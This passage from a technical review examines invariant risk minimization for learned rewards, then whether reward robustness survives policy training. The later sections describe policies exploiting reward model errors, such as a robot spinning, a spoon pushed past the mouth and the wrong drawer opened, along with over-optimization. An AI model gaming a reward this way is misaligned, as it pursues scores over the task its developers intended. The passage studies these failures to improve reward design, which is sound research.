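The same penalty works with other losses. For pairwise preferences, let $\Delta$ be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\mathbb E[\Delta\,\sigma(-\Delta)]$, which a developer could compute separately for each group of labellers. If longer answers win 60% of the time in one group and 70% in another, the best bonus for length is 0.41 in the first and 0.85 in the second, and no single bonus avoids the penalty. But if longer answers win 60% of the time in both groups, a bonus of 0.41 incurs no penalty, so IRMv1 keeps it.

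Ovinnikov and colleagues apply IRM to inverse reinforcement learning, treating each group of experts as an environment. They assume that all the experts do the task nearly optimally but have different preferences, such as a favourite route. A reward that explains every group equally well should then describe the task and leave out the preferences.

Their first version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, uses the usual exponential model of how likely the experts are to take a path $\xi$:

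$$p(\xi)=\frac{e^{\psi\cdot\varphi(\xi)}}{Z(\psi)}.$$

Here $\varphi(\xi)$ is a list of features of the path, $\psi$ holds their weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For group $e$, whose recordings have average features $\bar\varphi_e$, the average log-probability is $\psi\cdot\bar\varphi_e-\log Z(\psi)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\psi$ is the average of the features over the model's own paths, $\bar\varphi_{\text{model}}$. The penalty is therefore

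$$\lambda\,\lVert\bar\varphi_e-\bar\varphi_{\text{model}}\rVert^2.$$

Ordinary training matches the model's average features to those of the pooled recordings, while this penalty requires them to match each group's averages separately. Suppose one group of experts always reaches for the drawer from the left and an equally large group always reaches from the right. A model that reaches from the left half the time matches the pooled average. But if a feature is 1 for a reach from the left and 0 otherwise, its average in each group differs from the model's by 0.5, which adds a penalty of $0.25\lambda$ per group. The network can lower the penalty only by shrinking that feature. A feature for whether the drawer ends up closed has the same average in both groups, so it adds no penalty.

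If all the groups work under the same physics, the penalty can reach zero only if every group has the same average features, which is stricter than IRM's condition for labelled data. If one expert closed the drawer in 70% of attempts and another in 90%, the penalty would fall on the feature that defines the task. Ovinnikov and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all the experts are nearly optimal, but real demonstrators often differ in skill.

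The update rule they derive for the feature network also has a problem. Their appendix treats the gap between the averages as independent of the features, even though the gap is a difference between averages of those features. The resulting formula shrinks all the features in proportion to the squared gap, whether or not the groups agree on them. If the experiments used this formula, the penalty worked more like a general restraint on the reward than a way to select shared features.

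For larger problems, they use the adversarial approach, with a classifier's output as the reward. The program compares the policy with each group of experts separately and adds the IRMv1 penalty to the classifier's loss for that group. The penalty is large if rescaling the classifier's output would help it recognize that group's steps. The derivation shows that this version is equivalent to the first only when the policy's paths already follow the distribution that the reward implies, so it is an approximation for most of training.

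### What the reward tests found

Ovinnikov and colleagues first used a small grid world in which an agent must get from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts took different routes, and one group supplied most of the recordings (the text gives the numbers as 40, 10 and 1, but a figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3). The pooled reward overfitted the recorded routes. With the penalty, the reward reflected all three routes, more clearly at higher $\lambda$. The evidence consists of maps of the learned rewards. The researchers suggest that such a reward would be easier to reuse if obstacles blocked the way, but they did not test this.

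In the main experiments, the researchers retrained five simulated walking robots under changed physics. They learned each reward from ten recordings and compared pooled training, the IRMv1 penalty and a smoothness penalty, which limits how fast the classifier's output can change with its input. The table shows the true returns after random changes to body mass, averaged over five training runs. The rewards came from AIRL, an adversarial method whose classifier is structured to produce reusable rewards.

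| Robot | Demonstrators | Pooled | Smoothness | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

IRMv1 improved on pooled training for all five robots, but smoothness alone produced much of the gain on several of them. It gave 96% of the improvement for HalfCheetah, 81% for Walker2d and slightly more than 100% for Hopper. For Ant it gave about half, but the averages there are uncertain, with standard deviations of roughly 900 to 1,600. The advantage of the invariance penalty over smoothness is clearest for Humanoid, where smoothness made the reward much worse, although the pooled reward was already close to the demonstrators' level.

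The broader results favour IRMv1 more consistently. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other adversarial methods, and with changes to joint range, motor range and ground friction. The IRMv1 reward had a higher average return than the smoothness reward in 57 of the 60 combinations. It also did better in a simulated moon landing with altered gravity, wind and turbulence.

Part of this lead may come from how the settings were chosen. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four nonzero weights for the invariance penalty and two for smoothness, and selected the best weights separately for each robot, apparently using the same true returns that they report. They also tried the two penalties together, so some of the IRMv1 results may include smoothing. They acknowledge that the best $\lambda$ depends strongly on the task and that they can't find it automatically. Someone with a real robot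 and no access to the true reward in the new setting couldn't choose $\lambda$ this way.

A more basic doubt is whether the experts differed in the way IRM requires. To vary the demonstrations, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the actions of each robot's pretrained policy, with a probability of 30% at each step. Random noise doesn't give an expert a consistent habit, such as always reaching from the left. If every group received the same kind of noise, the groups were close to random subsets of one dataset, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that such subsets don't provide the diversity IRM needs. In that case, the penalty may have helped for the same reason as smoothness, by keeping the classifier from fitting ten recordings too closely.

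The tests also changed the robot's physics rather than its observations. They didn't vary lighting, camera or background, so the results don't show whether the penalty would teach a reward to ignore any of them. The penalty made no significant difference to the policies trained alongside the reward in the original physics. The gains appeared after retraining from scratch with new physics, and the tables don't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the new physics.

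### Invariant imitation without a reward

If the aim is only to copy the experts, a policy can be made invariant directly. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) trains such a policy from recordings, without a simulator or a reward. The method splits each observation into a part shared by all environments, which determines the expert's action, and a part specific to one environment. The policy takes only the shared part as input.

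Several loss terms enforce the split. A classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared part, and the encoder learns to make the classifier's prediction as uncertain as possible. Another term trains the two parts together to predict the next observation, so that the encoder can't discard useful information. A further term reduces the statistical dependence between the two parts, and a final term keeps the policy near states that the expert visited.

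Bica and colleagues tested this on three simple control tasks, to which they added irrelevant variables. They made these by copying some of the true variables and multiplying the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by a random number between −1 and 1 in the test. In a fourth task, a video game, they tilted the training images ten degrees left or right and kept the test images upright. Their policies generally earned higher returns than those of the competing methods.

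Bica and colleagues also added the IRMv1 penalty to four existing imitation methods. On the control tasks and the game, it generally didn't help and made training less stable. On hospital records, the policy had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added a variable that matched the doctors' decision 10% and 20% of the time in training and 80% in the test. The four methods predicted 78% to 79% of test decisions correctly, and adding IRMv1 changed their accuracy by between −2.8 and +0.8 percentage points. The new method reached 85.5%. Bica and colleagues argue that IRM is a poor fit for imitation because it ignores how each action affects later states.

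These results are compatible with those of Ovinnikov and colleagues, because policies and rewards have to transfer in different ways. Copying a policy requires the shared part of the observation to behave the same in every environment, which is true if only the lighting changes but not if the robot gains weight. The copied actions may be wrong for the heavier robot, but a good reward can still be used to train a new policy for it. However, Bica and colleagues tested changes in what the policy observes, which are closer to the lamp problem, and IRMv1 had little effect there.

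### A mixture that passes the IRMv1 test

Kamath and colleagues confirmed the warning that some predictors might pass the test without being invariant. Their case differs from the drawer example only in its numbers. Suppose a more careful annotator gets 10% of the labels wrong, and the lamp agrees with the label 80% of the time in A and 75% in B. The drawer is now the stronger signal in both laboratories.

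Write the reward as $f=ax_1+bx_2$. Let $\rho$ be the average of $x_1y$, which is now 0.8, and $\beta_e$ the average of $x_2y$ in laboratory $e$. The slope is zero when

$$a^2+b^2-\rho a+\beta_e\,b\,(2\rho a-1)=0.$$

Since $\beta_e$ differs between the laboratories, the equation can hold in both only if $b(2\rho a-1)=0$. One way to achieve this is $b=0$, which leaves the drawer alone (or a reward of zero). The other is $a=1/(2\rho)$, and then

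$$b^2=\frac12-\frac{1}{4\rho^2}.$$

This second solution doesn't exist in the original example, where $\rho=0.5$, because $b^2$ would have to be negative. With $\rho=0.8$, its weights are $a=0.63$ and $b=0.33$. Its penalty is zero in every laboratory, however often the lamp agrees with the label there. The table gives the risk of each reward, including in a third laboratory where the lamp agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

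| Reward | Weight on lamp | Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk with lamp reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Drawer only (exact IRM) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 with very large $\lambda$ | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

(Kamath and colleagues halve the squared error. They list 0.28 for the pooled reward with the lamp reversed, but the weights they give produce 0.30, or 0.61 without halving.)

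IRMv1 selects the mixture because the mixture has a lower training risk than the drawer. Raising $\lambda$ increases the reward's reliance on the lamp from 0.25 to 0.33. Adding more laboratories in which the lamp agrees with the label at least 72% of the time has no effect. The second solution appears once the annotator is right more than about 85% of the time, so better labels can make IRMv1 fail on a problem it would otherwise solve.

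The damage was milder in neural networks. With the usual network, IRMv1 did about as badly as pooled training on coloured digits with these error rates. It fell behind more clearly when the network processed shape and colour separately.

In small samples, the penalty can also outweigh the benefit of using the drawer. Suppose the annotators make 24% errors in A and 26% in B, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The best multiplier for the drawer is then 0.52 in A and 0.48 in B, so $0.5\,x_1$ has a penalty of 0.0004 in each. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ this adds 0.4 to the loss per laboratory, more than the 0.25 by which the drawer beats a reward of zero. Yet $\lambda$ had to be this large to reduce the lamp's influence to about 0.05. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments and similarly small deviations, in which enforcing a zero slope exactly leaves only the zero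 predictor. Ten recordings from a handful of demonstrators would usually show larger deviations.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) reaches a similarly negative conclusion about more general models. It gives exact conditions for success in a linear setting and finds that the method often does no better than pooled training. For nonlinear models, it proves that a classifier can come extremely close to the best value of the objective while relying heavily on spurious features for most test inputs. On data sufficiently unlike the training environments, such a classifier does worse than chance.

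### Pooled training as a competitor

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that compares IRM, pooled training and seven other methods under identical conditions. It has seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. The researchers trained 45,900 networks, holding out one environment for testing each time. They chose each method's settings, including $\lambda$, in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, on whole training environments left out one at a time, or on images from the test environment.

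| Settings chosen by | All datasets, pooled | All datasets, IRM | Coloured digits, pooled | Coloured digits, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving one out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's large advantage on coloured digits appears only when the settings are chosen using data from the test environment. This is unsurprising given the drawer example, where held-out data from A and B favour the reward that uses the lamp. When settings are chosen the same way on the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and pooled training averages 70.7%. Ovinnikov and colleagues use true returns for selection in their experiments, which has the same weakness as the last row of the table.

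However, DomainBed is not a strong test of IRM's central idea. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. IRM has little to remove if no spurious correlation varies between environments. Pooled training also benefited from a large pretrained network and from random crops and colour changes, which remove some nuisance features. *ERM++* (2023) tuned pooled training further and outperformed recent methods on the same benchmark. A developer whose demonstrators differ only in lighting or background should therefore try augmentation and careful pooled training first.

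### Repairs and tests since 2025

One line of work tries to strengthen the penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that a low training loss by itself makes the IRMv1 penalty small. If the total risk over the training environments is at most $\delta$, the squared slope of the risk in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the slope changes with $w$. A model that fits the training data almost perfectly by using a spurious feature therefore incurs almost no penalty.

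Suppose the lamp in the drawer example agrees with the label 99% of the time in A and 98% in B. A reward of $0.97\,x_2$ then has a penalty of only 0.0004 in each, and $0.5\,x_1$ has a lower IRMv1 objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1,800, compared with 12 in the original example. Large networks can bring the training loss close to zero even with noisy labels, by memorizing examples.

Yoshida and Slavakis replace the squared average slope with the average squared slope, so that positive and negative slopes of single examples no longer cancel. If $J_e$ is this quantity in environment $e$, their new penalty is

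$$\max_{\alpha}\sum_e\alpha_eJ_e,\qquad \sum_e\alpha_e=1,\quad \alpha_e\ge\alpha_{\min}.$$

A negative $\alpha_{\min}$ exaggerates the differences between environments, as if there were environments beyond those in the data. With two laboratories and $\alpha_{\min}=-1$, the penalty is twice the larger $J_e$, minus the smaller. For the original drawer data, the penalty is 0.75 for $0.5\,x_1$ and 1.82 for $0.7\,x_2$, and IRM with this penalty selects the drawer when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.45.

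The drawback is that the drawer now has a penalty too, because a quarter of the labels are wrong, while a reward of zero has no penalty. At these multipliers, the zero reward has the lowest objective once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.67, so the useful range is narrow. Yoshida and Slavakis report that their method consistently outperformed other versions of IRM on artificial data and four image datasets, but they tested classifiers, not rewards.

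A second line of work looks for the conditions under which the original penalty succeeds. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on three text collections: book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, news articles sorted by topic, and film descriptions sorted by genre. They created spurious correlations in three ways, first by inserting marker words that depended on the label, second by having a hidden variable influence both the label and the inserted words, and third by selecting texts so that an existing feature tended to go with the label. In the first and third, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none of the test texts.

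IRMv1 beat pooled training in all nine combinations of text collection and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate, as expected when a model gives up a useful shortcut. These results are much better than those on DomainBed, and the experiment's design may explain why. The researchers made the strength of the correlation differ widely between the two environments, and they trained only one linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which makes it hard to memorize the training data. The shortcut was also always wrong in the test data, which magnifies the benefit of ignoring it.

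The evidence is weaker on natural text. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for training on data from several sources, summarizes the same work and adds that the benefit depends on the amount of data and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. Besides inserted words, Grunenwald and colleagues studied associations between gender and profession in biographies, as well as actors' names. They found that IRM can reduce reliance on such features, but $\lambda$ needs careful adjustment when the feature carries real meaning.

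Language reward models usually end in a linear layer too, so a developer could copy this set-up by keeping the language model fixed and treating groups of labellers as environments. The groups would have to differ clearly in how much they favour, say, long answers.

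## Whether the robustness lasts when a policy is trained on the reward

A reward model error too small to matter on a fixed test set can still determine what a policy learns, because training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

### A small error under weak and strong selection

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as $r=q+0.2z$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $z$ is a nuisance feature such as length. Among the untrained policy's answers, $q$ and $z$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model ranks 94% of random pairs of these answers correctly.

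If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, its reward is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and the nuisance feature share this gain in proportion to their weights:

$$\mathbb E[q]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.04}}\times1.77\approx1.73,\qquad \mathbb E[z]=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1.04}}\times1.77\approx0.35.$$

The error does almost no harm here. Even choosing the best of a million answers would raise the nuisance feature by only about 0.95, and quality by 4.8.

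A trained policy can go beyond the range of these samples. If it raises $z$ by 50, for instance by repeating itself at great length, it gains 10 points of reward without improving quality. It could even lose 9 points of quality and still increase its reward. Best-of-N results like Crome's therefore test a reward model only under mild optimization pressure.

The usual penalty on the policy may or may not prevent this. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the initial policy's. If $z$ follows a normal distribution with unit variance, shifting its mean by 50 gives a divergence of 1,250. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 125 points, far more than the 10 points gained. But if the initial policy already produces an answer with $z=50$ once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always gives such answers has a divergence of only 9.2, and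 the penalty is 0.92 points. A test set of a few thousand pairs could easily contain no such answer.

### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts using the true reward and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on that model and, for comparison, another on the true reward. In table cells with two figures, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

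| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the reward model | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward | 45.0 / 3.4 | 277 / 124 | 16.6 / 10.3 |
| True reward | −42.7 / −5.6 | −27 / 129 | −47 / 248 |
| Success | 10% / 83% | 60% / 99% | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the bad policy in every task, so the failure came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

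In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the reward model had given it a small positive weight. Spinning pushed the speed far outside its usual range, just as the policy in the example does with $z$. When the researchers removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs, the policy performed much better.

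Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the reward model had misused a task feature. Nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth worked as well as the distance. The trained robot kept reducing the signed difference below zero, which moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. To correct this, the reward model needed training examples with the spoon behind the head, not invariance to nuisance features.

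Label noise also made policies worse without lowering test accuracy much. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. Hiding task features from the reward model harmed policies in a similar way. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, a policy trained on a reward model that received the food's position succeeded 97% of the time, well above the 60% in the table. When the reward model didn't receive the position, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information hurt only the reward model.

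For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. Performance rose sharply only after the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

### Over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the damage from optimizing against a reward model grows with training. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N selection to reach the same point on this curve. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

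Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much training data would help. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a divergence of at most $K$, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The formula also suggests that a developer should let $K$ grow with $\log M$, since a larger $K$ risks over-optimization and a smaller one wastes data. The formula fits well, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, though plain $\log M$ fits nearly as well in several cases.

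A reward model that relies on nuisance features may not produce even this slow improvement. In the theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from one normal distribution. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, all written by the initial policy, so no policy could find answers unlike those in the pool.

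### What reward benchmarks predict

Benchmark scores predict well how reward models perform at best-of-N selection. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, in which a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose from 16 candidates.

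Benchmark scores were much more weakly linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 of the reward models and found that the benchmark could identify poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built on a different base model from the policy's or had been trained on different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

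*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgment before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a justification that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Such a mismatch could be preferring a comforting answer for its bullet points.

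Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its justification also matched. This score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The comparison covers only a few reward models, several of which Lai's team had trained to give matching justifications. The models' ordinary accuracies on one benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to predict much. Still, the result suggests checking whether a reward model picks the better answer because of a task feature. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests rewards tailored to individual users, also reports that its scores track policy results more closely than other benchmarks do.

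The best reward model can depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same kind was rated 542. When the judges gave only a verdict, without reasoning first, the policy trained with the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

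A reward model can also be accurate but give the policy too little to learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined eight groups of four answers from late in training. A judge with 8 billion parameters and strong test accuracy gave nearly the same high score to every answer within each group. The policy is trained on score differences within a group, so these scores provided little guidance. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and produced the best policy. Invariance training that goes too far would be harmful for the same reason.

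*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the mismatch by showing that reward errors differ in their effects. Underrating a poor answer is usually harmless, because training moves away from it anyway. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help if the policy gives that answer often, since training might otherwise get stuck there for a long time. Ranking accuracy counts all these errors equally. Versions of this metric that weight errors by expected harm usually predicted how well trained policies performed better than ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

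Shang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy, that errors on very rare answers have a negligible effect. But the proof requires the initial probability of these answers to shrink exponentially with the length of training, so a policy trained for long enough can still find the answer with $z=50$.

### Checking the policy's own failures

Luo and colleagues propose testing a reward model on attempts by the policy it will train. In their drawer task, training on *Robometer* raised success by 10.2 percentage points and openings of the wrong drawer by 10.9. Before training, the reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a random success above an attempt on the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The 85% figure hid this problem because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize.

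The restrained policy's formula explains why both outcomes became more common. Under light training, an outcome $c$ grows if its average reward is above the average for all attempts:

$$\frac{\partial\log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb E[r\mid c]-\mathbb E[r].$$

Successes earned an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so training favoured the first two almost equally. To check for this, a developer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and compares their average rewards. In tasks where one outcome mainly replaces another, such as stacking the wrong cube instead of the right one, the developer compares those two. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. In one stacking arrangement that the check flagged, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to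 69%.

The repair makes the reward invariant to objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After each simulated attempt, the program returns those objects to their starting positions, renders the images again and scores the new images with the same reward model. An attempt on the wrong drawer then appears to make no progress. Policies trained this way matched those trained on the true success signal. On a real robot, the policy opened the wrong drawer 8% of the time before training, 24% after training on the original reward and 11% after training on the re-rendered one. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

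### Rewards computed from object motion

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds invariance into the reward function's input. Its method, FLORA, replaces the image with the positions of a few tracked points. A person or a detection program marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper and the lid of a box, once per type of task. In each new attempt, one network finds the same objects in the first frame and another tracks points on them in three dimensions. FLORA then expresses the points in coordinates centred on an object, so that moving the camera or the whole scene changes them little.

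A short computer program turns these positions into a progress score. A language model proposes candidate programs, and a numerical search adjusts their thresholds and weights on three of five demonstrations. The language model then revises the best candidates using their results, including those on the other two demonstrations. A candidate does well if its score rises over time, it identifies the current stage of the task, and the resulting reward is rarely negative. The lamp's colour can affect such a reward only by confusing the tracker. The method would not work for a task whose outcome shows only in appearance, such as toasting bread.

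Xu and colleagues tested the rewards on eight simulated tasks, then moved the objects and gripper by 40 cm, rotated the camera by 30 degrees, or changed the objects' colour and size. The first figure in each cell is the correlation between reward and time on successful attempts. The second is the correlation between the reward's ranking of successful, partly successful and random attempts and the true ranking. The researchers fine-tuned LIV on the five demonstrations and trained *ReWiND* on those demonstrations and a large collection of robot recordings.

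| Setting | LIV | *ReWiND* | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78, 0.42 | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.97, 0.80 |
| New positions | 0.55, 0.39 | 0.61, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.57 |
| New viewpoint | 0.69, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.41 | 0.88, 0.67 |
| New objects | 0.67, 0.39 | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.81, 0.53 |

FLORA was best in every setting, but its ranking score fell by 0.13 to 0.27 under the three changes, while *ReWiND*'s fell by 0.08 to 0.13 from a lower starting point. FLORA therefore already had much of its lead in the original setting.

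The retraining tests on a real robot arm showed a larger difference. Xu and colleagues froze the rewards learned for opening a box, changed the scene and trained new policies for 30 minutes. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Change | *ReWiND* | FLORA |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved 5 cm in each direction | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 2 | 15 |
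| First new box | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 17 |

Training on a success signal alone produced no successes in any of these settings. The short time limit favours whichever reward trains faster. In the original scene, *ReWiND* reached only 8 successes in 20 after 20 minutes, but all 20 after 40. Some of its low scores might have improved with more time, although its reward seems to have largely stopped working where it scored zero.

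### Perfect progress and poor ranking

To test whether the short program was necessary, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that received the same tracked points and was trained on the same objective. In the original setting, the network's score had a correlation of 0.99 with time, compared with 0.97 for FLORA. But its ranking of attempts dropped from 0.80 to 0.60.

All five demonstrations were successful, so any quantity that grows during a successful attempt satisfies the objective. In a peg-insertion task, for example, one scorer might measure how close the peg is to the hole, and another how far the gripper has travelled. Both scores rise steadily in every demonstration, but if the robot misses the hole and wanders around, the first stays low while the second keeps rising. A network can learn either scorer, whereas the language model tends to write programs about distances,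 contact and alignment because it has some prior knowledge of how such tasks work.

With objects in new positions, the network's ranking score was 0.52 and the program's was 0.57, a much smaller difference. Most of the program's advantage in this test came from recognizing failures in familiar scenes, and only a little came from robustness to the new positions.

FLORA also needs varied demonstrations. When Xu and colleagues restricted the demonstrations on a lever-pulling task to an eighth of the range of positions, the ranking score with new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17. The score in the original setting stayed at 0.89, so a developer who tested only there would have missed the drop.

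### Why some reward errors leave the best policy unchanged

FLORA doesn't use the progress score directly as the reward. It adds the change in the score to a separate success signal $R$, a technique called potential-based shaping. If $\phi(s)$ is the progress score, or potential, of state $s$, the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R'=R+\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

Over $N$ steps, nearly all the added terms cancel:

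$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^N\phi(s_N)-\phi(s_0).$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term on the right vanishes as $N$ grows. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

This is true even if the potential responds to a nuisance feature. Suppose $\phi$ is 1 in warm light and 0 in cold, and $\gamma=0.99$. The robot earns 0.99 by switching on the lamp, then loses 0.01 at every later step in warm light. The discounted losses add up to exactly 0.99, so the robot gains nothing overall. If the developer had used $\phi$ itself as the reward, the robot would have earned a point at every step in warm light.

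The cancellation is incomplete if training treats an attempt as over after a fixed number of steps. After 100 steps, $\gamma^N$ is still 0.37, so a robot that ends in warm light keeps 0.37 points. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes this bonus. Xu and colleagues prove their guarantee for tasks without such a cutoff. They also add a bonus for the highest progress reached so far, so that an attempt that lifts an object and then drops it earns more than one that never grasps it. In a finite attempt, this bonus can change the totals only if some of it is left at the end.

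Shaping can also slow learning without changing the best policy. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back, which lowers the progress score and gives a negative reward for the right movement.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that comparisons between reward functions should ignore differences that come only from shaping. A standard measure, the EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes shaping from both rewards and then measures their correlation, so it also ignores scale. But the result depends on which states the tester includes. Tien and colleagues found that, on the training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels. The order reversed on the states that the new policies visited.

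Shaping can't correct a wrong success signal. The guarantee is that the best policy under $R'$ is also best under $R$, whatever $R$ is. If $R$ rewards warm light, the best policy still switches on the lamp, however good the potential is. Xu and colleagues write that their formulation eliminates reward hacking by construction, but this can apply only to the shaping term. On their real robot, a classifier provides the success signal, and it can make mistakes. Such mistakes can be serious. Luo and colleagues found, for example, that *Robometer*'s success test accepted 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of the real successes.

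### Tests that would allow a fair comparison

A fair comparison would give every method the same recordings or preferences and the same base network. It would change one nuisance feature at a time, choose penalty weights without using the changed setting, and run the retraining test several times on each reward. It also needs two control policies, one trained on the true reward to show what is achievable in the new setting, and one trained on a pooled reward with ordinary augmentation. The tester should record the true outcome throughout training and count near misses and actions on the wrong object separately. Measuring ranking accuracy on the policies' own attempts before and after training would show whether the reward had become less reliable as the policy was trained on it.

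None of the experiments described so far does all of this. Crome's rewards were tested only with best-of-N selection. Wang and colleagues did train policies on their penalized rewards, but not alongside rewards trained with tie pairs. The retraining tests of invariant risk minimization did not vary lighting or cameras. None of the simulator experiments isolated the effect of randomized rendering on a reward.

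Xu and colleagues did not compare FLORA with *Robometer* or *RoboReward*, which learn from failures as well as successes, citing the large-scale pretraining and hours of fine-tuning that such models need. They also did not compare it with an image-based reward trained on the same five demonstrations and on recoloured, shifted and rewound copies of them, which would take less compute. That comparison would help show how much of FLORA's advantage on the real robot comes from tracking objects and how much ordinary augmentation could have achieved.

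## What each method must be told in advance

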